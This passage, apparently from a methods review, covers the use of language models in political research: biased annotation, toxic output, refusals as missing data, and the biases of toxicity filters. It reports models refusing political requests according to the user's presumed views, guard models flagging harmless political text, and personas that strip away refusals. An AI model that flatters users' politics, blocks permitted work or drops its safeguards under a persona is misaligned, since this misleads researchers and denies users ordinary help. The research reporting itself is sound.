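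High accuracy reduced the risk of a wrong conclusion but did not remove it. Accuracy here means the F1 score, which combines the share of a label's true cases that a model finds with the share of its uses of that label that are correct. On one task, labels with an F1 score of 93% still led to the wrong conclusion half the time. Agreement among human annotators did not predict which tasks were safe. In a regression on the possible causes, the type of prompt accounted for less than 1% of the explained variation. Prompts may still matter, because the regression explained only about 15% of all variation and counted accuracy, which a good prompt can improve, as a separate cause.

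Baumann and colleagues also tested 21 remedies that use a limited number of human labels. These differed in three ways:

- whether people labelled random texts, those the model was least sure about, or those where a second program predicted a mistake
- whether the researchers used the human labels alone, pooled them with the model's labels, or used them to correct the estimate statistically
- how they chose the model.

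Pooling left a false-difference rate of 30–38%, while using 100 human labels alone reduced it to about 10%. The statistical corrections also reduced false differences, in the best case to the expected 5%, but their rate of missed real differences was up to 60 percentage points higher than with pooling. Using 1,000 human labels and no model gave an overall risk of about 20%, the lowest average of any approach. Choosing the most accurate model for each task instead of always using GPT-4o lowered the risk by only about 4 percentage points.

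### Mistakes that models share

Different models often made the same mistakes when estimating public opinion. If they also do so when labelling texts, combining labels from several models will not remove the errors. *Are generative AI text annotations systematically biased?* (Stolwijk, Boukes and Trilling, 2025) tested this on 2,459 YouTube replies to satirical and other news videos, which human coders had labelled for qualities such as rationality. Four models labelled the replies using five prompts each, producing 20 sets of labels, most of which were about 85% accurate.

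If 20 annotators each made independent mistakes on 15% of replies, all 20 would match the human label on only $0.85^{20}$, or about 4%, of replies. All 20 sets of model labels matched it on about 20%. However, at least 13 of the 20 sets matched the human label on only about 80% of replies, compared with nearly every reply in a simulation with independent mistakes. The best-fitting simulation assumed that the model labels were scattered around a shared answer, which could differ from the human label.

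Because of these shared mistakes, all the models' labels showed a positive relationship between satire and the rationality of replies, while the human labels showed no significant relationship. Choosing the model with the best F1 score would not have helped, because for rationality the higher-scoring models were further from the human result. Some of the apparent mistakes may have been errors by the human coders, since 20 correct models would all disagree with a wrong human label. Stolwijk and colleagues argue that noise in the human labels cannot explain their findings, but a second set of human labels would have been a stronger test.

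A majority vote among models offers limited protection against labeling errors. *Conflict or Strategy?* (2026), which used three models to label French headlines about two parties, warns that a vote removes random disagreement but not any bias that all three models learned from similar news coverage. The study also used blinded human coders as an outside check.

Shared assumptions about politics can also exaggerate real relationships. In *Does Topic Sentiment Cause Perceived Ideology?*, Chatterjee (2026) examined 9,830 news articles that experts at AllSides had rated as left, centre or right. GPT-4o-mini, Llama 3.3 70B and a version of GPT-4o-mini fine-tuned on the experts' labels rated the same articles. Chatterjee then estimated how much a more positive tone towards a topic shifted the rating, holding the tone towards other topics constant.

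On the most partisan topics, warmth moved ratings in the same direction in all four sets of labels, to the right for Donald Trump or the Republican Party and to the left for Barack Obama or healthcare. On a scale where left is 0, centre is 1 and right is 2, a one-standard-deviation increase in warmth towards Trump moved the experts' rating by 0.043, the retrained GPT-4o-mini's by 0.045 and Llama's by 0.106. Models that were not retrained seem to rely too heavily on an article's warmth towards political figures, which would lead them to misjudge a conservative article that criticises Trump.

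Another reason Llama's figure may be too high is that Llama also measured the articles' tone. If it misclassified an article as friendly to Trump, it could make the same error when rating the article's ideology. That cannot be the whole explanation, since the untrained GPT-4o-mini also exaggerated the effects. The study did not alter the articles or control for the news outlet, so the title's use of "cause" depends on strong assumptions.

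### When a party name changes the label

Naming a different party changed some models' votes on the same parliamentary motion, and it can change labels too. In *Bias in LLMs as Annotators*, Vallejo Vera and Driggers (2024) tested this with 200 statements on immigration from Austrian party manifestos. A typical statement is "We stand for a modern and objective immigration policy". They showed it to two models from OpenAI and two from Meta, without a party name and then with each of four party names added after "We". The models had to label the position on immigration as "positive", "negative", or "neutral or unclear".

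The statements came from an experiment with ten human coders that Ennser-Jedenastik and Meyer published in 2018, so the effects on people and models can be compared. The table uses the coefficients that Vallejo Vera and Driggers report to show how much each party name multiplied the odds of a more positive label. A value of 1 means no effect.

| Party named | Human coders | Models |
|---|---|---|
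| Greens (left) | 2.9 | 8.9 |
| Social Democrats (centre-left) | 1.0 | 2.8 |
| People's Party (centre-right) | 0.9 | 0.7 |
| Freedom Party (far right) | 0.4 | 0.06 |

Only the names of the Greens and the Freedom Party had a significant effect on the labels people gave, but all four parties' names affected the models' labels. In the matching statistical analysis, the Greens' name raised the probability of a positive label by 22 percentage points for people and 45.6 for models. GPT-4o also agreed less with the human coders when the text named the Freedom Party (0.37) than when it named the Social Democrats (0.68), on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement.

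The direction of the effect is clear, but its size is less clear. In a second analysis, which does not adjust for differences between the statements, the Greens' effect on the models was 13.9 points. Vallejo Vera and Driggers compare people and models only in the first analysis. Inconsistent labels pull the multipliers in the table towards 1, so if the ten people were less consistent than the models, that would account for part of the difference.

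A party name can help a model label a text correctly. A vague promise of an "objective" immigration policy probably means something different from the Freedom Party than from the Greens, and this kind of background knowledge helped GPT-4 with the tweet about Down syndrome. But relying on the name is a fault when the purpose is to compare what parties say. If the labels partly reflect each party's reputation, a study will find that the parties differ even where their statements are identical, and it may miss a party's change of position. Deleting party names reduces the problem, but a model may still recognise a party from its slogans or politicians.

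Other details about the source can have similar effects. *Epistemic Constitutionalism* (2026) describes an experiment in which four AI systems rated their agreement with policy statements. DeepSeek Reasoner's agreement with a statement supporting Taiwan's independence fell from 85% to zero when the prompt attributed the statement to "a person from China". The experiment measured agreement rather than labelling, but a model's labels could shift in the same way if it confuses the two tasks.

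### Human annotators and newer models

Human labels are a flawed standard too. In Törnberg's first study, experts, crowd workers and GPT-4 all guessed "Democrat" too often, crowd workers most of all. Vallejo Vera and Driggers review research that found annotators' gender and partisanship can affect their labels, though not consistently. For example, gender effects among US annotators did not appear among Dutch ones. Cheap human labels can be especially poor. In *LLMs outperform outsourced human coders on complex textual analysis*, Bermejo, Gago and colleagues found that models reproduced experts' labels on Spanish news articles better than outsourced coders did.

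People's mistakes are easier to notice, however. When a conservative and a liberal annotator disagree about a post, the disagreement shows in the data, and the research team can discuss it. A single model applies the same tendency to every text, so running it again does not reveal the problem. A team of like-minded students could also share a bias that doesn't show in their labels.

Some disagreement may not be error. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) repeats labelling tasks from 14 political science studies and argues that researchers should also ask whether a text and a coding rule support one stable answer. It proposes using disagreement among models to measure how ambiguous the texts are, and reporting a range of results instead of assuming one correct label for each text. The results of Stolwijk and colleagues suggest that this range will be too narrow where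 models share a bias, because they will agree on texts that people find ambiguous.

There is little evidence on the best models of 2026. *Definitional Sensitivity in Media Bias Detection* (2026) includes Claude Sonnet 4.6 among four models that rated news articles for bias under different definitions, alongside 354 people. But the party-name experiment included no models newer than GPT-4o and Llama 3.1, and Baumann's tests included none newer than GPT-4o and Qwen3. Larger models did better in Baumann's tests, but with diminishing returns. Going from 8 to 70 billion parameters lowered Llama's risk by only 5 points. It is not known how much further newer training methods have reduced the risk. The party-name test is easy to repeat on any new model because it needs no gold labels.

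## Explicit output and the refusals that replace it

Researchers who generate thousands of political texts should expect some to be hateful, threatening, violent or sexual. Developers have trained newer models to write less of this, partly by refusing requests. But refusals leave gaps in the data, because the opinions a model declines to write are often ones that real people hold.

### Why base models write explicit text

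Some of the documents that a base model learns from are hateful. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measured toxicity in GPT-2's training text with Perspective, an automated tool that estimates the probability, from 0 to 1, that a reader would find a text rude, disrespectful or unreasonable. Of the roughly eight million web documents, 4.3% scored at least 0.5, the paper's threshold for toxicity, even though OpenAI had left out links from a list of sexually explicit and otherwise offensive Reddit forums. At least 40,000 of the documents were pages shared on r/The_Donald, a forum to which Reddit had restricted access, and 4,000 were pages shared on r/WhiteRights, which it had banned.

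Political prompts can resemble the settings where toxic text occurs. If a prompt reads like an angry forum post about immigration, the most likely continuation is another angry post. *GLaM* (2021), which describes a Google language model, reports that the toxicity of the model's continuations closely followed that of the prompts. *Language Model Behavior* (2023), a survey of earlier research, reports that models are also substantially more likely to write toxic text when a prompt mentions certain groups, such as refugees or disabled people. Neither source directly compares political prompts with other prompts, but both effects should be common in political research.

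Even rare events become likely in a large run. If each text has the same independent probability $p$ of being explicit, the chance of at least one explicit text among $n$ is

$$1-(1-p)^n.$$

If 1 in 1,000 generated texts is explicit, a run of 5,000 will contain five explicit texts on average, and the chance of at least one is $1 - 0.999^{5000}$, or 99.3%. That chance passes 50% after 693 texts. Real rates can be higher. *Scaling Language Models* (2021) reports that 0.4% of the text generated by Gopher, a base model with 280 billion parameters, scored above 0.5 for toxicity, compared with 0.8% of its training text. At Gopher's rate, 5,000 texts would include about 20 toxic ones.

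### Early measurements

Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from web pages, split each in half, and used the first half as a prompt. They tested five models, including GPT-3, by having each one continue every prompt 25 times. GPT-3 wrote at least one toxic continuation for 87% of the toxic prompts and 50% of the harmless ones.

If every harmless prompt carried the same risk, a toxicity rate of 2.7% per continuation would be enough to produce the 50% figure over 25 continuations, because $1 - 0.973^{25}$ is about 0.5. The true rate is higher if some prompts are riskier than others. The researchers deliberately drew the prompts from as many toxic sentences as harmless ones, so at least a third of the harmless prompts must be the first halves of toxic sentences. Ordinary prompts would probably lead to less toxic text, but they would still lead to some, because all five models typically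 wrote something toxic within 100 attempts even without a prompt.

Explicit output can also be biased against particular groups. Abid, Farooqi and Zou (2021), in *Persistent Anti-Muslim Bias in Large Language Models*, gave GPT-3 the opening of a story in which two Muslims walk into an unnamed place. Words associated with violence appeared in 66 of 100 completions, compared with 13–15% when the characters were Christians. The word list was crude and included "shot", which also matches an order for vodka in one of the printed completions. But false matches can occur with any religion, so they are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

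Abid and colleagues reduced the violence by starting the prompt with a sentence that praised Muslims. The rate of violent stories fell to 46% across 50 adjectives, and to 20% with the best six. But the praise also changed the subject of the stories, which were often about money after "luxurious". A researcher who uses this method to prevent explicit output may end up with data on a different topic.

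McGuffie and Newhouse (2020), in *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models*, examined whether extremists could use GPT-3 for propaganda. GPT-3 gave neutral and mostly correct answers to plain questions about the QAnon conspiracy theory, but after a few examples written by a believer, it answered as a believer too. It could also imitate discussions on a neo-Nazi forum. McGuffie and Newhouse printed results from their first or second attempt at each prompt, which limits cherry-picking, but they reported no rates. Their study is evidence of what GPT-3 could write when steered, but provides little evidence of how often it would write such text in an ordinary project.

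Dutta, Khorramrouz and colleagues (2024) audited ten models, including Google's PaLM 2 from 2023, and obtained toxic text about both Democrats and Republicans. Their paper, *Down the Toxicity Rabbit Hole*, gives only examples and no rate for either party.

### What instruction tuning changed

Further training can make a model less toxic. When Gehman and colleagues trained GPT-2 on additional non-toxic documents, the share of harmless prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 48% to 23%. Blocking a list of offensive words reduced the share only to 43%, so most of the toxicity did not depend on those words.

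Instruction tuning had a large but uneven effect. *Muslim-Violence Bias Persists in Debiased GPT Models* (Hemmatian, Baltaji and Varshney, 2023) repeated the story experiment with InstructGPT, the tuned version of GPT-3. Human raters applied a stricter standard, checking whether each story attributed a crime to the characters. InstructGPT wrote few violent stories when the prompt named a religion. When the prompt instead used personal names common among the religion's followers, the rate rose several-fold and was highest for Muslim names. Tuning seems to have weakened the model's association of violence with the word "Muslim" more than with Muslims themselves.

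ChatGPT was worse than InstructGPT when the prompt named the religion, though better than the original GPT-3, so a later model is not always safer. When researchers put names in persona prompts, a safety check that uses only group labels could miss much of the problem.

Personas can also undo some of the effects of tuning. In *Toxicity in ChatGPT*, Deshpande, Murahari and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT speak as 90 personas about countries, religions, professions and other subjects. Most requests asked for something negative. The table gives the average toxicity of the worst of five answers and the probability that ChatGPT answered a hostile request.

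| Persona | Toxicity | Probability of answering |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.11 | 0.13 |
| "A good person" | 0.06 | 0.17 |
| "A bad person" | 0.62 | 0.96 |
| Democratic politicians | 0.25 | 0.67 |
| Republican politicians | 0.27 | 0.64 |
| Liberal journalists | 0.30 | 0.74 |
| Conservative journalists | 0.29 | 0.74 |

Having ChatGPT speak as a politician from either party more than doubled the toxicity of its output and removed most of its refusals. The difference between the parties is small, depends on which 20 American politicians the researchers chose, and reverses among journalists. A better predictor than party was how likely an earlier OpenAI model was to call the person "bad", which had a correlation of 0.7 with ChatGPT's toxicity when imitating them. A model that tends to describe one party negatively could therefore make that party's simulated supporters more toxic than the real ones.

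### Explicit output in newer models

Persona effects persist in later models. *Evaluating Chinese Large Language Models* (2025) tested four models and found that negative personas increased toxicity the most in all of them, while positive ones made little difference. The effect on refusals varied by model, so counting refusals is a poor way to estimate how toxic the remaining answers are.

In everyday use, explicit output can be rare. *@GrokSet* (2026) analysed replies that Grok, xAI's chatbot, posted publicly on X, and found that 0.09% were toxic. Three annotators read all 366 flagged replies and found that in some cases a user had told Grok to adopt a persona, and in others Grok had copied a hostile user's tone. At that rate, which is close to the 1 in 1,000 in the example above, 5,000 replies would have a 98.9% chance of including at least one toxic reply. Simulated political arguments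 would probably have a higher rate, since they rely on personas and hostile exchanges.

Nudo, Pandolfo and colleagues (2025), in *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents*, simulated 1,186 people who had posted about the 2024 US election on X. They had six models from the Gemini, Mistral and DeepSeek families reply to the same posts these people had replied to. The models received either the person's political leaning alone or their nickname, profile and some earlier posts. About 5% of the real replies were toxic. Models given only a political leaning wrote mostly non-toxic replies, but Gemini wrote toxic replies more often than the real people did when given their earlier posts.

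The extra information had a similar effect on political content. DeepSeek's replies for Republican users matched their side 45% of the time when it was given only their leaning, and 95% when it was also given their earlier posts. But for neutral users, the share of neutral replies fell from 71% to 13%. Nudo and colleagues also found that the models caricatured right-leaning users more than left-leaning ones. Adding real posts to make simulated people less bland may therefore make them too partisan and too hostile, especially on the right.

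An average toxicity rate can hide errors of this kind. *Towards Operational Validation of LLM-Agent Social Simulations* (2025) compared a simulated technology forum with a real one on the website Voat. The simulated opening posts were about 3.8 times as toxic as the real ones, but the comments were only 0.85 times as toxic. The forum wasn't about politics, so the figures may not apply to political debate, but a simulation of that debate could also make opening posts too toxic and comments not toxic enough.

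### Refusals as missing data

The gaps that refusals leave in a dataset are rarely random. Suppose 30% of the public holds a hostile opinion about immigrants. A model refuses to express it 60% of the time, and refuses to express other opinions 5% of the time. Among the answers that remain, the hostile opinion has a share of

$$\frac{0.30 \times 0.40}{0.30 \times 0.40 + 0.70 \times 0.95} \approx 15\%.$$

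Half of the group is missing. Simulating more people to replace them does not help, because the model refuses the new ones at the same rates.

Refusals can also depend on who is asking. In *ChatGPT Doesn't Trust Chargers Fans* (Li, Chen and Saphra, 2024), simulated users introduced themselves to GPT-3.5 and then asked for a political argument or proposal. The requests covered 15 issues that divide Americans. GPT-4o classified each reply as a refusal or not.

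| User's stated politics | Right-leaning requests refused | Left-leaning requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 44% | 68% |
| Liberal | 76% | 40% |

GPT-3.5 was more willing to argue for a position that the user probably already held. If a conservative user made 1,000 requests for each side, they would get 560 right-leaning texts and 320 left-leaning ones. A liberal user would get 240 right-leaning texts and 600 left-leaning ones. Refusals were much more common than in normal use, because the researchers kept only requests that GPT-3.5 refused for some test users and answered for others. The useful result is therefore the difference between users, which shows in refusals the same kind of sycophancy that Törnberg and Schimmel measured in survey answers.

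This can happen even when the user doesn't state a party. When the user supported an American football team with a more conservative fan base, GPT-3.5's pattern of refusals was closer to its pattern for conservatives. Details that a researcher adds to make a prompt more natural could therefore change which texts are missing from the data.

Refusals are also hard to count. When users introduced themselves, GPT-3.5 used fewer stock phrases such as "I'm sorry", but it did not refuse less often overall. It changed the subject or gave gentle advice instead. A search for stock phrases would miss these replies, and the researcher might mistake them for real answers.

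Treating a refusal as a neutral answer can create a false result. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (2026) measured how far models shifted towards the user's presumed views. On climate change, the estimated shift for Google's Gemma was 0.20 with refusals excluded and 0.69 with each refusal scored as the midpoint of the scale. Gemma mostly refused users who were sceptical of climate science, so the midpoint scores made it look as if it had moved towards their views. Reporting refusals separately, by topic and persona, avoids this.

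### Softened text

A model can also comply with a request but tone down the opinion. Savoy (2024), in *How good is GPT at writing political speeches for the White House?*, had GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o each write 370 State of the Union addresses in the style of six presidents, from Reagan to Biden. Although each prompt included the real address from the same year, only 1.3% of GPT-3.5's words and 1.0% of GPT-4o's expressed negative emotions, compared with 2.1% of the presidents'. Positive words made up more than 7% of the generated speeches and 4.3% of the real ones. The generated speeches were far shorter, so they may have left out passages on war or crime. Still, both models' speeches were more positive than those of any of the six presidents.

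Simulated discussions also tend to be too agreeable. In *How Large Language Models play humans in online conversations* (2025), GPT-4 imitated Reddit users during the 2016 US election. Its comments usually supported the forum's preferred candidate or took no side. *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) describes the same tendency towards consensus in other simulations and attributes it mainly to the training that makes models helpful assistants. This explanation fits the tendency towards neutral labels in Kotte's audit, but comparing base and tuned versions of the same model would test it better.

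Softening is harder to detect than refusal because every request gets an answer. A survey researcher might see a full set of polite, plausible replies and conclude that the public is less angry than it is. Comparing the replies with real people's answers to the same question can show whether the model has toned down the language.

### Provider rules on political text

A provider can also stop a project altogether. While Savoy was generating the speeches, OpenAI warned that some of his organisation's requests had broken its usage policies, which restricted political campaigning and lobbying. It demanded that the prohibited use stop immediately and threatened to suspend access if the problem continued after three days. Savoy was studying the style of addresses that presidents had already given, but the requests apparently looked like campaign work.

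If a provider suspends a researcher's account halfway through a run, the missing texts could bias the data. If the researcher generates all the left-leaning texts first, most of the missing ones will be right-leaning. Generating the texts in random order limits this bias. Providers change their rules, so researchers should check the current version and, if a project could look like campaigning, ask the provider before they start. Researchers who run an open-weight model on their own machines don't depend on an account that a provider can suspend, though the model's licence may have its own restrictions.

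### When a dataset needs offensive text

A hate-speech classifier needs examples of hate speech, including hate speech that contains no slurs and is easy to miss. The 2022 dataset ToxiGen provides such examples. According to Dutta and colleagues, a language model wrote text about minority groups while a toxicity classifier tried to detect what was toxic, a process that favoured hostile text the classifier failed to recognise. Their own collection of more than 1.3 million responses complements ToxiGen by covering far more groups and containing more open calls for violence.

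Opinion research sometimes needs offensive text too. When Argyle and colleagues had GPT-3 list words describing each party's supporters, many of the answers were insults. Real partisans also insult each other, so a model that replaced these words with polite ones would have hidden the hostility that such a survey question can measure. Researchers therefore need to decide before generating data which kinds of explicit output they will keep and why.

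Dutta and colleagues hired no outside annotators to read the text, in order to protect their mental health. They relied mostly on automated analysis, and an experienced social scientist did all the reading. This spared other people, but it left most of the collection unread and made the human checks depend on one person's judgement. With a larger team, researchers could compare readers' judgements, but more people would be exposed to the content. Shorter sessions, advance warning of the content and the freedom to stop can reduce the burden on readers.

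Readers of the published work face a smaller version of the same problem. Gehman and colleagues printed toxic training documents uncensored so that readers could see what the scores meant. Deshpande and colleagues hid the names of the groups under attack. Dutta and colleagues also hid the names in their main text, but put the full versions in a supplement with a warning. The supplement lets other researchers check the labels without showing the text to everyone who opens the paper. Survey participants have less choice about what they see, so explicit text accidentally included in a questionnaire can do more harm than the same text in an appendix.

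## Automatic filters and what they remove

Researchers rarely have time to read every generated text, so they often use an automatic filter to remove explicit ones. The filter works on finished texts and is separate from the safeguards that developers build into the model. It may be a word list, a toxicity classifier, a moderation service or a judge model. These differ in which explicit texts they miss and which harmless ones they remove.

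### Word lists

A word-list filter removes any text that contains a banned word. Each text either matches or doesn't, so the researcher chooses the words instead of a score threshold. The filter misses hostility expressed in ordinary language and removes harmless texts that contain a banned word.

In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021), Dodge, Sap and colleagues studied the word list used to filter C4, a large collection of web text for training language models. The list was originally meant to keep offensive words out of a search engine's suggestions. The researchers sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into groups by topic, and only 31% fell into groups that were largely sexual. Other groups were about medicine, law and politics, and some of the removed documents discussed same-sex marriage, including debates about legislation.

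The banned-word list removed 42% of documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in white-aligned English. Some of the documents were offensive, so these figures don't measure how often the list removed harmless text. A statistical model assigned each document's dialect from its vocabulary, so the same word could both influence that label and trigger the document's removal. The rates would probably be lower for single sentences, since one banned word is enough to remove a whole web page. Dodge and colleagues advise against using word lists to clean web text.

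### Toxicity classifiers

A toxicity classifier is a program that learns from texts people have rated for rudeness or abuse. Gehman and colleagues used Perspective, which Google's subsidiary Jigsaw launched in 2017, on GPT-2's training text. Perspective gives each text a toxicity score from 0 to 1 and separate scores for threats, insults and attacks on identity. The researcher picks a threshold, often 0.5 or 0.7, and removes every text that scores above it.

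The toxicity score is easy to misread. Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues (2026), in *Bye Bye Perspective API*, explain that Jigsaw normalised it against a collection in which half the texts were toxic. Suppose a score $s$ is the correct probability of toxicity in such a collection. In a collection where the prevalence is $p$, the probability $q$ that a text with the same score is toxic follows from

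$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

If 1% of the texts are toxic, a text that scores 0.7 has a 2.3% chance of being toxic, and the score must be 0.99 for that chance to reach 50%. Real scores do not follow the formula exactly, so researchers should choose the threshold by testing it on labelled examples from their own data.

Perspective also does not account for who is speaking or to whom. It scores only the first 501 characters, so a generated speech that turns hostile in its third paragraph can pass. It performs poorly on some political text. Hartmann and colleagues cite a test on tweets by members of the US Congress in which its F1 score for detecting incivility did not exceed 0.33 at any threshold.

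Classifiers can also mistake a dialect for abuse. In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) report that Perspective gave "I saw his ass yesterday", a harmless sentence in African American English, a toxicity score of 95%, compared with 6% for "I saw him yesterday". They also trained classifiers on two popular collections of labelled tweets. The first classifier labelled 46.3% of the inoffensive tweets in African American English as offensive, compared with 9.0% of those in white-aligned English. For the second, which labelled tweets as abusive, the corresponding figures were 26.0% and 4.5%.

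Overall accuracy did not reveal this problem. The first classifier was more accurate on African American English, at 94.3% compared with 87.5%, probably because annotators had labelled most of those tweets offensive, so "offensive" was usually counted as correct. The labels were also questionable. When Sap and colleagues told a new group of annotators the likely dialect of each tweet, the average rating of how offensive the tweets in African American English could be to anyone fell from 0.55 to 0.44 on a scale from 0 to 1.

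A classifier's error rate can also change with the model that wrote the text. For *HateBench* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, 2025), three researchers labelled texts about identity groups written by six language models, and 7,838 of the texts were usable. Perspective wrongly flagged 18.5% of the non-hateful texts by GPT-3.5 and 53.7% of those by GPT-4. Profanity appeared in 17% of GPT-3.5's non-hateful texts and 53% of GPT-4's. Many of the texts came from prompts designed to bypass the models' safeguards, so the rates for ordinary political statements are probably lower. Still, a researcher who switches to a new model should test the filter again.

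### Moderation services

Companies sell moderation services to websites that need to check users' posts, and OpenAI offers one free. A researcher sends a text to the service and receives scores for categories such as hate, violence and sexual content. Some services also return a yes-or-no flag based on the provider's threshold.

*Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested four of these services and Perspective in 2024. The table shows their results on Civil Comments, a collection of long comments from news sites, and ToxiGen, a model-written collection whose hate speech is mostly implicit. Half the texts in each were hateful or toxic.

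| Service | Civil Comments: false alarm rate | Civil Comments: false benign rate | ToxiGen: false alarm rate | ToxiGen: false benign rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 7.5% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 51.9% |
| Google | 58.4% | 1.8% | 39.1% | 35.5% |
| Microsoft | 20.4% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63.9% |
| OpenAI | 17.1% | 25.6% | 5.6% | 33.2% |
| Perspective | 3.3% | 20.9% | 1.2% | 75.4% |

OpenAI's false benign rate on ToxiGen may be a misprint, because the accuracy reported beside it (70.3%) implies a rate of about 54%. Either way, every service missed at least a third of the implicit hate speech. Generated political text may contain a lot of it, since instruction-tuned models tend to avoid slurs.

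Some of these errors come from the threshold. On ToxiGen, a randomly chosen hateful text had a higher Perspective score than a randomly chosen harmless one 83% of the time, yet Perspective missed three-quarters of the hateful texts. A lower threshold would have caught more of them but also flagged more harmless texts.

Mentions of identity groups also cause false alarms. ToxiGen's sample included 400 texts about Jewish people, half of them harmless. Google's service labelled 385 of them toxic, so it must have wrongly flagged at least 185 of the 200 harmless texts. A filter with this fault could remove most of a collection of statements about antisemitism or religious freedom.

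Even encyclopedia articles can trigger moderation. In *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues*, Dai, Lurie and colleagues (2025) sent 3,121 Wikipedia pages on social issues to OpenAI's moderation service and asked chat models to repeat them. The systems flagged or refused 1.2% to 3.9% of the pages, and the rates varied by topic.

### Judge models

A judge model receives a text and a written rule, such as "Flag insults and threats against a group, but not criticism of a policy", and returns a label or a rating. The researcher can fit the rule to the project, and the rule's wording partly sets the threshold for removal. If the judge returns a rating from 1 to 5, the researcher also chooses the rating at which to remove a text.

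One judge model may flag too much text and another too little. In *Safety-Flag* (2026), Llama 3.1 8B flagged 85% of harmless texts and missed 8% of harmful ones, while OLMo 2 7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. These are averages over several test collections, including one designed to provoke excessive caution, but the difference between the models is far too large to be due to chance. A judge may also share the faults of the model that wrote the text, as in the TwinViews audit.

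Guard models are judge models trained specifically to detect harmful text, often with a default set of rules that may not suit political research. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran three guard models on 257,210 web sentences that two word lists and two classifiers had let through. Politically sensitive content accounted for 22.8% of the "unsafe" or "controversial" verdicts from one of them, Alibaba's Qwen3Guard. A researcher who removes everything it flags could therefore delete statements simply for being political.

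Guard models disagree with one another. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, Qwen3Guard scored 0.60 with MD-Judge, but only 0.30 with Meta's Llama Guard 3. Guard models can also miss context. *Policy Over Purpose* (2026) found that Llama Guard 3 often flagged slurs that members of the targeted group had reclaimed for friendly use.

Two students read 500 of the sentences that Stranisci and colleagues had collected and would have kept 91.3% of those that guard models flagged. The share of false alarms among all flags may differ, because the sample deliberately included many sentences on which the systems disagreed, and the students were deciding what to remove from training data, not whether a text was explicit.

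### How false alarms add up

When explicit texts are rare, even an accurate filter mostly flags clean ones. Suppose a collection has 14,000 statements, of which 140 are explicit. A filter catches 90% of the explicit statements and wrongly flags 5% of the clean ones. It finds 126 explicit statements and leaves 14, but also flags 693 of the 13,860 clean ones. In general, the share of flags that are correct is

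$$\frac{p\,(1-\text{FBR})}{p\,(1-\text{FBR}) + (1-p)\,\text{FAR}},$$

where $p$ is the prevalence of explicit text, FBR the false benign rate and FAR the false alarm rate. Here it is $126/819$, or about 15%.

Suppose a higher threshold lowers the false alarm rate to 1% but catches only 70% of the explicit statements. The filter then flags 139 clean statements and misses 42 explicit ones, and 41% of its flags are correct. The better threshold depends on what happens to the flagged statements. A low threshold makes sense if people will read them and restore the clean ones. If the software deletes everything it flags, a low threshold can remove a lot of good data.

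The same overall false alarm rate can also hide a difference between the two sides. Suppose each side has 7,000 statements, 70 of them explicit, and the false alarm rate is 3% on the left and 7% on the right.

| Side | Explicit statements removed | Clean statements removed | Statements left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 63 | 208 | 6,729 |
| Right | 63 | 485 | 6,452 |

The filter still flags 693 clean statements in total, but the data now contain 277 more left-leaning statements than right-leaning ones. Randomly deleting 277 left-leaning statements would make the numbers equal again, but it would not restore the 485 right-leaning statements the filter removed. If most of those were strongly worded statements on immigration, the right-leaning half would now be milder and cover immigration less.

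With paired statements, the researcher can remove both members of a pair whenever the filter flags either one. This keeps the two sides equal in number and matched in topic. It also discards more data, up to 819 pairs in this example, and topics that often trigger the filter will still be underrepresented on both sides.

### Evidence of political bias in filters

There is good evidence that filters treat dialects and identity groups differently, but much less on whether they treat the political left and right differently. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) tested whether mentioning a party affects a judge model in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*. They put a short introduction before each of 5,000 harmless comments, describing the comment as part of a discussion, and compared introductions about Democrats or Republicans with a neutral one. The table shows the change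 in the false alarm rate, in percentage points.

| Judge model | Democrats mentioned | Republicans mentioned |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.00 | +0.16 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | +0.38 | +1.16 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | +0.18 | +1.06 |

All three models produced more false alarms when the introduction mentioned Republicans, but the effect was small. For GPT-3.5, the gap between the parties would mean about 55 extra removals in 7,000 statements, compared with 277 in the example above. The experiment changed only the introduction, but real left- and right-leaning statements also differ in topic and vocabulary, which could make the gap larger or smaller.

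Other researchers gave judge models a political persona. In *SubData* (2024), three models flagged more hate speech with left-leaning personas than with right-leaning ones, whichever group the text attacked. The left-leaning personas seem to have a lower threshold for hate speech in general, rather than favouring particular groups. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (2025) found the same pattern in Llama 3.1 8B when the targets were political groups. But with Qwen2.5 32B and Llama 3.1 70B, personas were more sensitive to hate against their own side. These results show that political instructions can bias a judge, but researchers seldom give a filter a persona, so the results don't show that an ordinary judge is biased.

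All three guard models in the study by Stranisci and colleagues flagged a sentence accusing Democrats of letting in foreigners to gain voters, but the word lists and classifiers did not. One of the students objected that removing the sentence would mean losing a political point of view. This one example doesn't show whether the guard models would also flag similar accusations against Republicans.

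None of these studies measured false alarm rates on left- and right-leaning statements matched for topic and tone, which researchers would most need to know. The direction of any bias may well depend on the topic. A filter that flags the word "gay" could remove more statements for same-sex marriage than against it, while one that flags harsh language about migrants could remove more statements for deportation than against it.

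Researchers can measure the gap in their own data by having people label a random sample from each side before filtering. If the true rates were 3% and 7%, a sample of 300 clean statements per side would estimate the difference with a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so the study could easily miss it. With 1,000 per side, the standard error falls to about 1 point.

### Why slant needs a different filter

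A toxicity filter cannot detect political slant in polite text. The two TwinViews statements on business regulation are equally civil, and a collection with 9,000 statements in favour of regulation and 1,000 against it could pass unflagged, because the filter scores each text separately and does not measure the balance between sides. Even with equal numbers, one side may have better arguments. The filter would miss this too, since a courteous argument gets a low toxicity score whether it is strong or weak.

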